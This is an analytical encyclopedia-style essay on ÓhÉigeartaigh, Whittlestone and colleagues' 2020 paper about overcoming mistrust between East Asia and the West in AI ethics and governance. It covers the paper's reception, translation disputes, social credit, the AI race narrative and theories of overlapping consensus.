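# "Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance" (2020): Argument, Proposals and Reception

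## What is the paper, and who took notice of it?

*Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020), by ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, is an article in the journal *Philosophy & Technology* about how East Asia, Europe and North America might work together on artificial intelligence (AI). Its five authors argue that people often underestimate how much misunderstanding, relative to fundamental disagreement, undermines trust between these regions. They expect deep disagreements to remain, but think these need not prevent useful cooperation, because cooperation does not require agreement about every area of AI, and because people can sometimes agree on practical questions while disagreeing about the values behind them. They want academics to do much of the early work, and leave the power politics of states and companies largely to later research.

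In the paper, AI ethics means questions about how people should develop and use AI systems, given the effects those systems may have on wellbeing and on values such as autonomy or dignity. AI governance is the practical work of securing ethical use through regulation, technical standards or softer measures such as guidelines. The two overlap, since a published principle can become the starting point for a rule, and the authors mostly treat them as one process. Cross-cultural cooperation means groups from different cultures and nations working together to develop, use and govern AI for society's benefit, which does not require the same rules everywhere. "East" and "West" are shorthand for East Asia and for Europe and North America. The authors cite the information ethicist Charles Ess's warning that these terms come more from colonial history than from any accurate description of the countries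 they cover.

Cooperation of this kind would let advances in one country reach others and let researchers pool expertise. The authors also worry that without it, states and firms under competitive pressure may spend too little on making AI safe. Their last reason is that search engines and self-driving cars cross borders and have to work under several regulatory regimes at once.

### Authors, workshop and special issue

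Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh and Jess Whittlestone, who contributed equally, worked with Yang Liu at the University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Yi Zeng worked at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's centre for AI ethics and safety, and Zhe Liu at Peking University's Centre for Philosophy and the Future of Humanity. All except Whittlestone also belonged to the China-UK Research Centre for AI Ethics and Governance in Beijing. That centre supports the kind of joint research the article recommends, so the authors had a stake in their own proposals, as they acknowledge in a footnote.

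The article draws on a workshop about cross-cultural trust that the authors held on 11 and 12 July 2019. Participants came from Cambridge and Bath in Britain; the universities of Hong Kong, Peking, Fudan and Keio; the Chinese Academy of Sciences; and the China centre of the Berggruen Institute, a think tank. No American university is listed, although mistrust between the United States and China is the article's leading example. The authors say the participants could not represent the range of opinion in their regions.

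They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Several of the article's observations therefore rest on the word of unnamed people. These include the claims that organisers had excluded Chinese participants from workshops on the geopolitics of Chinese AI, and that Chinese views of the West tend to equate it with the United States. Such remarks may well be right, but nobody who wasn't at the meeting can follow them up with the speakers.

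The journal published the article online on 15 May 2020 and placed it in a special issue on intercultural digital ethics that December. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Intercultural digital ethics at the OII* describes the field as the study of ethical issues in digital technology from different cultural and social perspectives. According to the call for papers, which Floridi circulated as *CfP on Intercultural Digital Ethics* (2019), the motive was that Western ethical perspectives had dominated the debate and crowded out others. A symposium at Oxford followed the call in December 2019.

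In *Introduction to the Special Issue on Intercultural Digital Ethics*, Aggarwal (2020) sorted the contributions into three sets. The first is about how a global framework for digital ethics could leave room for different cultural values, and it includes the article by ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues. It also includes a commentary by Pak-Hang Wong, who wants the human rights approach to AI to give culture more weight, and a paper by Ess (2020), *Interpretative Pros Hen Pluralism*, which offers a form of ethical pluralism as the alternative to colonisation by computer. The second set draws on particular traditions, including Islamic thought and Ubuntu, a communitarian moral philosophy from sub-Saharan Africa. The third, on race and colonialism, bears directly on the main objection to the scope of ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues' article.

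### The barriers

ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues count mistrust among the biggest barriers to cooperation and trace it to two sources. The first is a history of political tension between the United States and China, which had grown much worse in the years before they wrote and encouraged people to describe AI development as a race between East and West. The second is what they are careful to call a perception that the two sides' philosophical traditions leave them with irreconcilable values, for example on data privacy.

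Particular uses of AI have probably added to the mistrust. The article's Chinese examples include the tracking of Uighur Muslims and the social credit system, a set of schemes that rate the trustworthiness of people and firms. Its American examples include immigration control, software that assesses the risk posed by criminal defendants, and the public influence of the technology giants. Hostile rhetoric from officials makes the mistrust worse. Patrick Shanahan, then US deputy secretary of defence, told his department's staff that "we want to be the threat". Kiron Skinner, the State Department's director of policy planning, said at a forum in 2019 that China would be the first great-power competitor "that is not Caucasian". All of the article's examples of hostile rhetoric are American, while its quotations from the Chinese government are offers to cooperate. This selection makes the mistrust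 look more one-sided than it probably was.

Power is another kind of barrier. Experts from many countries might agree on an ethical framework and still fail to restrain the United States, China or the large multinationals based there. The authors admit that they do not know how far existing alliances can influence such actors. They respond briefly with historical cases in which networks of experts influenced governments, and they put power relations first among the subjects for further research. Their thesis compares the importance of misunderstanding and disagreement over values but leaves out power, so a reader could accept it in full and still hold that rivalry between states matters more than either.

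The remaining barriers are practical. Researchers live far apart and often lack a common language. Immigration restrictions keep some of them from meeting, and scientists publish mostly in English, which puts the burden of translation on those who work in other languages.

### Where rules must match and where they may differ

Cooperation also risks letting one or two nations impose their values on the rest. The authors therefore want to separate the issues that need international agreement from those that regions can settle themselves.

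Military AI is their main example of the former. Systems that select and attack targets automatically could violate human rights and international humanitarian law. If armed forces automate information gathering, decisions and responses, events may move too fast for human judgement, and a conflict may escalate when neither side wanted it to. Each state may gain an advantage by building such systems, but without common standards they could all become less secure. No state can reach the safer outcome through its own restraint alone, which is the usual argument for a treaty.

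They also single out systems built in one region and used in another. The article does not explain why, but an obvious reason is that the people affected by such a system may have had no say in the rules governing how it was built.

In health care, by contrast, regional rules may be acceptable and even necessary, because different cultures may weigh the trade-offs in medicine very differently. The authors cite a 1999 comparison which found that Chinese and American specialists in internal medicine held to different ethical standards.

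This division is rough. A diagnostic program built in one country and sold to hospitals in another falls on both sides of it, and the paper gives no test for deciding such cases. It treats deciding what belongs on each side as itself a task for cross-cultural cooperation, because the answer depends on what people in different places need and how the systems affect them there.

### The regions left out

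The paper focuses on East Asia, Europe and North America for three reasons. These regions led in AI technology. They also dominated the discussion of its ethics and governance, supplying 22 of the 28 countries taking part in the AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization and hosting most of the prominent conferences. Finally, talk of a race and of incompatible values had strained cooperation between them.

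The article leaves out Africa, Latin America, South Asia and the Middle East, where most of the world's people live, so it is open to the charge that it repeats the imbalance its special issue set out to correct. The authors concede that a full analysis would have to consider every nation, and they write that later work should address the inequality between countries that lead in AI and countries that import it. They would not want the leading regions to dominate even if those regions could agree on everything, and they write that "all global communities to be affected by AI must be included and empowered". They defend their focus by arguing that better relations between the leading powers would lower tension for everybody and yield lessons for frameworks that accommodate more diverse values.

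Two other papers in the same issue take a different approach. In Aggarwal's summary, Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac ask AI researchers to build a decolonial critique into their technical practice, centred on the vulnerable peoples who bear the worst effects of innovation. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal argue that people mostly picture AI as white, and that this aggravates existing biases and distorts judgement of the machines' potential benefits and harms. Cave had also written with ÓhÉigeartaigh in 2018 against describing AI as a race between nations, so the two lines of criticism have an author in common.

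Against this background, the concession looks sincere but incomplete. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues recommend research with experts from developing countries and want conferences to move between continents, but their plan still begins with the leading powers. If China, the EU and the US reach an understanding first, other countries may inherit standards they had no part in writing, and a promise of later inclusion does little about that. The objection is weaker against the claim about mistrust, which concerns the leading regions and would have to be tested with evidence from them. Participation did widen a little later. *The 3rd Cross-cultural AI Ethics and Governance workshop* (2023), a record of the 2022 meeting in a series that began in 2019, lists speakers from Malaysia, South Africa and Brazil.

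### Reception

The authors published the article in English and Chinese, as they noted in an announcement for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. CNBC, the American business news channel, reported on the article in 2020, as CSER also recorded.

That July the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a Canadian non-profit, published *Research summary* by Alexandrine Royer (2020). It covers the article's argument and recommendations at some length but overstates the central claim. Royer writes that misunderstanding and mistrust are "often more of a barrier" to cooperation than fundamental differences are. The authors say only that misunderstanding matters more, relative to disagreement, than people tend to think. If most observers attributed a tenth of the mistrust to misunderstanding and the true share were a third, the authors would be right and Royer would be wrong. Royer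 also misidentifies the source of a disputed translation, which the authors use as an example of a Chinese ambition that English readers took for a bid for dominance. It comes from the State Council's 2017 plan for developing AI, but Royer attributes it to the Beijing AI Principles, an ethics document from 2019.

Three years after publication, the paper reached a more general audience through *Noema*, a magazine of the Berggruen Institute, whose China centre had taken part in the 2019 workshop. In *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance*, Gabbott called the paper "fairly remarkable" and said it had received "surprisingly little attention beyond the insular world of academics". Gabbott built much of the essay around the paper's arguments and interviewed ÓhÉigeartaigh, who pointed to the Pugwash conferences, where American and Soviet scientists kept talking throughout the Cold War. ÓhÉigeartaigh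 added that any race in AI was between American technology companies.

Gabbott also says the authors argue that "a near-term settlement on international AI law is achievable", but they don't. They are optimistic about "greater" cooperation, but they don't tie it to a date or a treaty, and they deny that it requires common rules for every area of AI. Their main example of binding regulation is European, and they present it as a case of international expertise informing one region's rules. Their only remark on how long agreement might take concerns much more powerful future AI systems, for which they write that the necessary collaborations and agreements "may also require decades of work".

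## Does mistrust over AI come mainly from misunderstanding?

ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues claim that misunderstanding contributes more to mistrust, relative to disagreement over values, than people assume, but not that it is the main cause. Testing this claim would require estimates of how much of the mistrust comes from misunderstanding and how much people think does, and they provide neither. Elsewhere they write that misunderstandings "at least partly" fuel the mistrust, which is easier to defend but would be true even if misunderstanding mattered very little.

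The paper describes cases in which Western or Chinese observers seem to have misunderstood the other side. Such a case supports the claim that misunderstanding causes mistrust only if the observers' belief is false and people trust the other side less because they hold it. The paper concentrates on showing that the beliefs are false.

### Data privacy

Many people in the West assume that China protects personal data less strictly than the United States or Europe, and attribute this to different values. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues say such claims usually come with little evidence. In November 2019, China's Ministry of Public Security banned 100 apps that failed to meet its data privacy standards, and it investigated 683 over the year. In December, the industry ministry listed 41 apps that had to change how they handled data. Shandong province had brought a case against 11 companies in 2018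 for infringing personal information.

Western privacy protection is also patchier than the contrast suggests. Gabbott points out that the United States has no federal privacy law covering every type of data, and only a handful of states have comprehensive laws. Chinese observers who treat America as representative of the whole West therefore miss how differently Europe regulates.

The enforcement figures show that Chinese regulators police companies. They do not show how Chinese rules compare with European ones or what the Chinese government may itself do with data. China has since passed a general privacy statute, the Personal Information Protection Law, which took effect in November 2021 and applies to government bodies as well as companies. But government bodies, including public security agencies, have much more latitude than companies, because they can process data without consent where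 their statutory duties require it and need not notify people if notice would impede those duties.

Hine and Floridi (2022), in *Artificial intelligence with American values and Chinese characteristics*, describe a similar imbalance. They report that the Chinese government has more latitude to collect personal information and deploy algorithms. They also cite research finding that Chinese surveillance systems favour recall over precision, meaning that they identify more of the people the authorities want but also wrongly flag more people.

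So the paper was right that Chinese companies cannot do as they like with personal data. But Western fears about privacy in China are probably at least as much about the state, and the 2021 law offers little reassurance about that.

### The social credit system

ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues cite several scholars who dispute the way Western journalists and politicians have often described social credit, as an Orwellian scheme that gives every Chinese citizen a score. The system is a web of separate schemes with room for different interpretations, and was not designed as a single platform for rating 1.4 billion people. Financial institutions issue most of the scores, and many of the measures target fraud and corruption in local government. According to one of their sources, key components of the system, including blacklists and widespread surveillance, already exist in democracies such as the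 United States.

The suspicion persisted after these corrections. In September 2021 the United States and the European Union said in a joint statement that they had "significant concerns" that authoritarian governments were piloting social scoring as a means of control. They named no country, but Hine and Floridi remark that "social scoring" is almost synonymous with China. Hine and Floridi also warn that no progress is possible if the United States declares a use of AI unacceptable and then refuses to talk about it.

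Yet Hine and Floridi, who want more dialogue with China, list social credit beside mass surveillance as a method that reflects the government's desire to keep autocratic rule. Someone who learns that there is no single national score can still object to the blacklists. The comparison with democracies doesn't settle the matter either, because much depends on whether a blacklisted person can challenge the decision before an independent court. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues partly anticipate this, allowing that there are likely to be genuine reasons for concern about the system both now and later.

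### "A" or "the" primary centre

ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues discuss a phrase in China's 2017 plan for AI, from the goals that the State Council, China's cabinet, set for 2030. They give its meaning as "a primary AI innovation center of the world" and criticise DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), which has "the world's primary AI innovation center". Eric Schmidt, formerly executive chairman of Google's parent company, then told an audience that by 2030 the Chinese "will dominate the industries of AI", and added that their government had said so. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues grant that the change of wording is slight in one sense, but they think the original suggests leadership and progress, while the later versions suggest dominance.

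The phrase in the State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017) is 成为世界主要人工智能创新中心, literally "become world main AI innovation centre". Chinese has no articles, so the translator must supply "a" or "the". The adjective 主要 can mean "main", "primary" or "major", and could describe one such centre or several.

Near the beginning of the plan, in a passage the authors do not use, the State Council writes of 世界主要发达国家, which DigiChina translates as "the world's major developed countries". The same words for "world" and "main" plainly refer to a group there, so the milder reading is at least as natural as the stronger one, although this can't prove what the drafters meant.

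The stronger reading is harder to blame on Western translators because China's state broadcaster, CGTN, also published it. On 21 July 2017, the day after the plan's release and eleven days before DigiChina's version appeared, Wang (2017) wrote in CGTN's *China aims to build leading AI industry by 2030* that the country expected to be "the world's premier AI innovation center", though the report drew partly on Reuters. The same day, the Chinese business outlet Yicai Global used the softer "a global innovation center" in *China Issues Guidelines on Developing AI*. The Associated Press, an American agency, also used the indefinite article, writing of a "leading world center" in *China announces goal of AI leadership by 2030*. English versions therefore differed within China as well as outside it.

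The paper takes its milder version from unnamed workshop participants and from Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. As Gabbott quotes her, China wants to be a global centre and "not 'the' only or exclusive center". Fu may well be right about the Chinese, but a retired diplomat has an obvious reason to prefer the reassuring interpretation, and the paper does not mention this. It also relies on Fu for the claim that the plan is driven more by China's own economic and social needs than by a wish for superiority.

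Much of the plan does concern such needs, including an ageing population, health care and pollution, but other passages are competitive however the disputed phrase is translated. The State Council wants to build a "first-mover advantage", seize the strategic initiative in international competition and occupy the "commanding heights" of AI technology. The plan calls for AI to support military command decisions, war-gaming and defence equipment. It also says AI has an "irreplaceable role" in maintaining social stability, partly because it can detect changes in how groups think and feel. A Western official who read an accurate translation of the whole plan might be more worried than one who had only heard Schmidt.

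Schmidt's remark goes beyond either translation, because a country can be the main centre of innovation without dominating the industry. The choice between "a" and "the" matters more in careful academic work. Hine and Floridi suggest that China may not be seeking sole leadership, but they also reason that to become "the world's primary" centre, China would have to take the lead from the United States. That inference doesn't hold if "the" is replaced with "a".

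Public spending is a clearer example. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues cite research suggesting that widely reported American figures for Chinese public investment in AI research may be wrong by a factor of ten. Hine and Floridi think the two governments probably spend on a similar scale outside defence. They also show that Chinese targets are poor evidence of Chinese strength. Regional governments' targets for the size of their AI industries in 2020 added up to more than double the national target of 150 billion yuan, while one estimate put the whole core industry at 57 billion yuan in 2019. Americans who take such targets at face value will overestimate China, an error directly relevant to the fear of losing a race.

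### What surveys can and cannot show

For evidence about the public, ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues cite Johnston and Shen (2015), whose analyses of opinion surveys suggest that Americans and Chinese each hold misperceptions about the other nation's traits. This supports the claim that the misunderstanding is mutual. But the evidence concerns national character in general, and a person can be wrong about how hard-working or peaceful foreigners are without being wrong about their government's use of AI.

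More recent surveys compare attitudes to AI itself. For *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues surveyed 52 people in Germany and 60 in China. Each participant rated 15 statements about AI's possible future, drawn at random from 71, for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. The Chinese participants were more optimistic and the Germans more cautious. But when the researchers modelled overall value, perceived benefit had a larger effect than perceived risk on the Germans' ratings (0.715 and −0.337), while the two had about equal effects on the Chinese participants' ratings (0.484 and −0.463). That does not fit the idea that Europeans care about risk and Chinese people care only about progress. The researchers used small convenience samples, so neither result is strong evidence about the two countries as a whole.

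Larger studies in their literature review suggest that culture is not the only explanation for differences in attitudes to AI. A survey of more than 10,000 people in eight countries, not including China, found that worry was more common in rich countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and excitement more common in India, Brazil and Nigeria. This pattern could reflect economic conditions as much as differences between East and West. A 2025 survey across 20 countries found that sociodemographic factors explained most of the differences in attitude; men, younger people and the better educated were more positive. A 2022 comparison of German and Chinese samples found that the Chinese participants were more accepting of AI, but found no corresponding difference in fear.

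These results give the paper's argument some support, since they suggest that people overstate the role of national values in attitudes to AI. However, the review also cites evidence that support for government control of technology is stronger in China than in Germany. It is hard to tell whether that difference reflects values, media or the difficulty of criticising a government in a survey.

None of this measures misunderstanding. Brauner and colleagues asked people what they thought of AI, not what they thought people in the other country believed or did. To test the thesis directly, researchers could record what Americans and Chinese people believe about each other's AI policies, correct the false beliefs of a randomly chosen group, and check whether that group became more willing to cooperate. If the group's trust hardly changed, the paper's thesis would be doubtful even if all its examples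 were sound.

### Mistrust among the well informed

Some mistrust is based on facts, such as China's use of AI to profile Uyghurs in Xinjiang and support their detention. Hine and Floridi write that such abuses may prevent collaboration, and better translations of Chinese ethics guidelines would not change that. They might make matters worse, because readers could compare the guidelines with China's conduct. Gabbott, for example, takes this surveillance as proof that China is far from carrying out the commitments to privacy and dignity in the Beijing AI Principles.

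Chinese mistrust also has a factual basis. The United States put the telecoms company Huawei on a trade blacklist during the first Trump administration, and in October 2022 it restricted China's access to advanced chips. The introduction to Guancha's interview *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), on a Fudan University site, describes almost a decade of mounting pressure to constrain China's technology industries. Washington did intend to slow China down, so a Chinese official who believes this is not misunderstanding American policy.

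Fu Ying, on whom the translation case relies, gave much the same account at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, where she said that American efforts to blockade Chinese technology had poisoned the atmosphere for cooperation (CGTN 2025). Her complaint is about a conflict of interests. Officials may also find it useful to call such a conflict a misunderstanding. In June 2023 Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, told the US secretary of state that Washington's "wrong perception" of China was the root of the two countries' tensions, and in the same meeting demanded that Washington stop "suppressing" Chinese technology.

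ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues concede much of this. They expect deep disagreements to remain over the relationship between individual, society and state, over how closely the civil, private and military sectors should work together, and over particular social policies. They recommend starting with misunderstandings partly because this would show where the real disagreements are. Starting there makes sense even if misunderstanding turns out to be the smaller cause of mistrust. But the chip controls suggest a third cause, rivalry for power, which they leave out when they compare misunderstanding with disagreement.

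Hine and Floridi put more weight on this third cause. They analysed 16 American policy documents from the Obama, Trump and Biden years alongside 4 national and 28 local Chinese ones, using both word counts and close reading. They conclude that the two countries' visions of a good society with AI need not be fundamentally incompatible, and that much of the barrier to cooperation is the desire for political power and dominance.

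Their counts also show that the US is more preoccupied with China than China is with the US. The full 2021 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt chaired, mentions China 205 times. Only one of the four national Chinese documents mentions America. It does so eight times, mostly alongside the EU or Japan or in connection with technical standards. But Chinese planners may simply avoid naming rivals in public. The 2017 plan says a good deal about international competition but never names the competitor.

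### Who gains from the race narrative

Since 2020, ÓhÉigeartaigh has given more weight to interests in explaining the mistrust. In his 2023 interview with Gabbott, he said that any race was among American companies, and worried that they were using the need to stay ahead of China "to justify pushing ahead faster than would be ideal". Gabbott also reports his view that many technologists deliberately amplify the rivalry. The 2020 article presents Schmidt as misled by a translation, but Gabbott's essay describes him as an influential advocate of the race and says his venture capital firm had invested in companies that won federal contracts.

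The contrast is explicit in the headline of a later article by ÓhÉigeartaigh, *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can match people across most intellectual work. In 2026, one of his co-authors made the argument at greater length in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which is based largely on their forthcoming paper.

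That article describes how companies have used the rivalry to get what they want. Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate in 2018 that restricting facial recognition could leave American firms behind Chinese ones. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million defence deal in 2022. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website warning that a California safety-testing bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and one official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

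Transformer compares this with what China appears to be doing. The government's "AI+" policy doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The policy, translated by the American research centre CSET as *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), encourages the adoption of AI across nearly every industry and part of society between 2025 and 2035. The article also reports that Beijing has not made a concerted effort to centralise computing power, as a state-led AGI programme would require. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". Graham Webster is one of the specialists who see little of Silicon Valley's messianic story in Chinese discussion. He helped to produce the translation that the 2020 paper criticises.

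This later work keeps the idea that Americans hold false beliefs about China but explains them differently. The 2020 paper attributed them mainly to poor translation, lack of contact and careless generalisation, all of which academics can do something about. But if companies profit from a false belief, they have reason to repeat it even after scholars correct it, and exchange programmes won't remove that incentive.

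However, a claim can be true even if people profit from it, and some people who believe the rivalry is real have arguments that do not depend on misreading Chinese plans. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first, and he wants allied democracies to restrict China's access to chips. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the Chinese Communist Party would come to recognise the importance of AGI. Evidence that Beijing has not yet organised itself around AGI does little to undermine that prediction, which is about what the party will do once it sees what the technology can do. Amodei is likewise concerned with what a Chinese government could do with such systems, whatever it intends today.

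Some Chinese sources also describe a contest. Hine and Floridi cite a 2019 analysis according to which China saw itself in a "race of two giants" with the United States. Hürriyet Daily News' *'Marathon at F1 speed'* (2025) reported that China used its AI conference in Shanghai to claim global leadership and present itself as an alternative to America. Farquharson, in *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*, summarises the Chinese scholar Huang Ping, who believes that differences in political and value systems shape the competition and that its outcome will decide between a world of "universal values" and one of "plural civilisations". Huang favours spreading applications over costly basic research, which is similar to how ÓhÉigeartaigh and his co-authors describe Chinese strategy. Huang still thinks the stakes could not be higher, so a country can decline to race for AGI and still see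 itself as competing with the United States over AI.

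## Can cultures agree on AI rules while disagreeing about values?

Clearing up misunderstandings between China and the West would still leave real differences over values. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues think people can often agree on practical rules anyway, and they explain how using incompletely theorised agreement, from legal theory, and overlapping consensus, from political philosophy. The two ideas are related, as they say, but take nearly opposite approaches to reaching agreement.

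### Two ways to agree

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "incompletely theorised agreement" for agreement on a particular case or rule among people who disagree about the underlying theory, or who have none. Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, gives the example of protecting endangered species, which one person supports out of duty to nature, another because the species keep ecosystems stable, and a third because an obscure plant might yield a medicine. People can likewise accept a 60 mph speed limit, and apply it to a particular driver, without any theory of punishment. Sunstein is mainly concerned with judges, who have many cases, little time, and colleagues they must keep working with. He thinks they should argue at the lowest level of abstraction that settles the case.

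In *The Domain of the Political and Overlapping Consensus*, the philosopher John Rawls (1989) asked how a constitutional regime can keep the allegiance of citizens whose moral views diverge. He argued that they can support the same political conception of justice, each for their own moral reasons. In an example from the Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), a Catholic might support it because of natural law and a secular humanist for other reasons. Rawls distinguished this from a modus vivendi, a truce that each side keeps only while the balance of power makes it worthwhile.

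Sunstein says in a footnote that he is most interested in people who disagree on general principles but agree on individual cases, whereas Rawls is more interested in people who disagree on particulars but agree on abstractions. Negotiators who followed Sunstein would put aside the meaning of fairness and ask, say, whether a bank may refuse a loan without human review, while those who followed Rawls would look for a principle they could all endorse. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues want practical norms, as Sunstein does, and want several moral traditions to support them, as Rawls does.

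Sunstein's judges also have an advantage over governments negotiating about AI, which can leave the talks without an agreement. The judges work within one legal system, where a court has to reach a decision and the loser has to obey it.

### Human rights and the nuclear ban

The main evidence for overlapping consensus across cultures comes from the philosopher Charles Taylor. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues write that Western philosophies and Buddhism differ greatly in how much importance they give to the human agent, yet both "seem to end up grounding the same norms of human rights".

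Taylor (1996), in *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights*, separates norms of conduct from the reasons behind them. The Western language of rights combines legal norms with a philosophy that justifies them. The legal norms treat a protection as something a person owns. Someone with a right to life can help to enforce that right and, in principle, waive it, which doesn't follow from the statement that killing is wrong. The philosophy gives great importance to the individual and to individual consent. Critics such as Lee Kuan Yew, the former prime minister of Singapore, object to both the law and the philosophy. Taylor thinks another culture might adopt one without the other, though he suspects both would have to change.

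Taylor's Buddhist example is Thailand, where reformers were trying to ground rights in their own tradition. As Connolly explains in a blog post on comparative philosophy, he saw promise in the Buddhist beliefs that individuals must take responsibility for their own enlightenment and that non-violence forbids coercing others.

This is weaker support than ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues suggest. They write as though the world has already grounded shared human rights in different traditions. Taylor asked whether such a consensus was possible. He believed it was, partly because he was optimistic by nature, and he admitted that it was not entirely clear what the consensus would be about. Buddhists themselves disagree about human rights. In *Buddhism and the Idea of Human Rights*, Schmidt-Leukel describes a Sri Lankan scholar, L.P.N. Perera, who found at least a similar tendency in the Pali scriptures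 for every article of the Universal Declaration. Schmidt-Leukel contrasts him with the law professor Peter Junger, also a Buddhist, who wrote an essay called "Why the Buddha Has No Rights".

The Carnegie Council's *A Proposal for an "Unforced Consensus"* (1996), a report on the workshop where Taylor presented his paper, includes a caveat from Donald Emmerson, a participant, that authoritarian states leave people little room to arrive at an unforced consensus. A Chinese government document on AI may therefore be weak evidence of what Chinese people would agree to.

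ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues' other example is the Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty, which they say could not exist if practical agreement required consensus on fundamental ethics. At the United Nations, 122 states voted to adopt the treaty in 2017, and it entered into force in January 2021. Its parties include the Holy See, Thailand and Bangladesh, so states with very different religious traditions have accepted the same rule. But none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, so the treaty binds only countries without nuclear weapons. The equivalent for AI would be a ban on advanced systems signed only by countries that cannot build them.

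The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 would have been a better example for the paper. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France all belong to it, so ideological rivals have accepted the same binding rules. They also had an obvious common interest, since the treaty lets those five keep their nuclear weapons for the time being and bars its other members from acquiring any. Rivals can evidently make binding agreements without sharing a philosophy, but agreement is much easier when it serves all their interests.

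### Thin norms and fragile agreements

In *What Should We Share?*, Wong (2009) asks what sorts of different reasons two cultures could have for adopting the same norm.

The reasons might be moral ones, drawn from each culture's own values. But no culture has a single set of values. Western utilitarians may defend a rule that Kantians reject, and Chinese thought includes several schools of Confucianism as well as Daoism and Zen. People can therefore find grounds in the same tradition for both accepting and refusing a norm, as Perera and Junger's disagreement suggests. Wong argues that without a standpoint independent of the traditions, nobody can say which grounds should prevail.

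The reasons might instead be pragmatic, appealing to benefits that people can recognise whatever their philosophy. In 2006 the philosopher Søraker used such reasons to argue against widespread regulation and surveillance of the internet. Wong replies that if China ignored this advice, critics could accuse it of incompetence but not of doing wrong. Wong thinks a shared norm must allow others to condemn whoever breaks it, so a norm based only on pragmatic reasons has too little moral content. Wong also doubts that these reasons are neutral, because they tend to treat economic progress as the most basic value.

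ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues discuss a related worry, which Søraker had acknowledged, that agreements of this kind may be fragile because they lack substantive moral grounding. They agree that a consensus with little moral content would be concerning. But they follow Søraker in replying that a proper overlapping consensus should be more robust than other agreements because several philosophical perspectives support it.

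This answers the charge of thinness, because if Buddhists and Kantians each have moral reasons for a norm, each can condemn a violator in their own terms. It doesn't answer Wong's point that the same traditions may also justify rejecting the norm. The authors could have replied that a treaty needs only enough support in each country, and that no rule has ever had the support of every philosopher. Wong, who grants that shared rules are practically important in international law and professional codes, might even accept this.

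The claim about robustness is harder to defend, because it matters who holds the reasons. Suppose, for illustration, that each reason has a 90% chance of remaining persuasive over the next decade, independently of the others. A country with two reasons for a rule, either of which would be enough, has a 99% chance of keeping at least one. But if China has one reason and the United States has another, the agreement needs both to last, which has an 81% chance. If both countries relied on the same reason, the chance would be 90%. So more justifications strengthen an agreement when each party has several of its own, but when each has only one, relying on different ones makes the agreement more likely to fail. Such an agreement may still be the best available, since the two countries may have no reason in common.

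Taylor had a similar worry, for different reasons. In the version of the essay he published in 1999, he treats agreement on norms as a first stage, which will remain fragile if each side thinks the other's spiritual basis is false or inferior. His remedy is for each side to understand what moves the other. That fits ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues' case for exchange and translation, but it also means that the parties can't just set aside their disagreement about values.

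"Robust" could also mean better justified. Connolly sets out the usual objection that finding a norm in many traditions shows that people hold it, not that it is right. For example, the major religions may once have agreed on practices that oppressed women. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues make almost the same point against consensus on high-level principles, but do not apply it to the kind of consensus they favour.

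People who support a rule for different reasons may also disagree about what it covers, and might not find out until a hard case arises. Wong cites the Thai philosopher Soraj Hongladarom, who defends privacy on Buddhist grounds as a protection against human evils such as greed. Western arguments more often start from autonomy. Supporters of either argument would condemn a company that secretly sold medical records. But if the patients had knowingly agreed to the sale, someone who valued privacy for the sake of autonomy might see nothing wrong, while someone who valued it as a check on greed might object as strongly as before.

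### The same words in different places

ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues are encouraged by the overlap between published AI principles. The Beijing AI Principles, like Western documents, call for respect for "human privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy and rights", and for systems that are fair, transparent and predictable. They warn that countries may interpret and rank the same principles differently. This is a bigger problem for their argument than they acknowledge, because they expect people to disagree about abstractions and agree about practice, but the documents show agreement on the abstractions.

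Sunstein also describes cases where people agree on a principle but disagree about how it applies. People who know that murder is wrong disagree about abortion, and people who favour racial equality disagree about affirmative action. Legislators require regulations to be "feasible" and let officials who had no part in the bargain decide what that means. He counts these as incompletely theorised agreements and thinks they make some constitutions possible. But courts and agencies have the authority to decide what such principles require within a country, and no international body has that authority over AI principles.

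In *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, Fung and Etienne (2021) compare eight principles from a Chinese national committee, which are separate from the Beijing AI Principles, with seven requirements from the European Union's expert group. Both texts promote fairness, privacy, safety and transparency. The European fairness principle is about protecting people from discrimination on grounds such as gender, ethnicity or disability. The Chinese one is about upgrading all industries, narrowing the gaps between regions and preventing data monopolies. The European privacy principle protects people from both the state and companies, while the Chinese one targets only companies and malicious actors.

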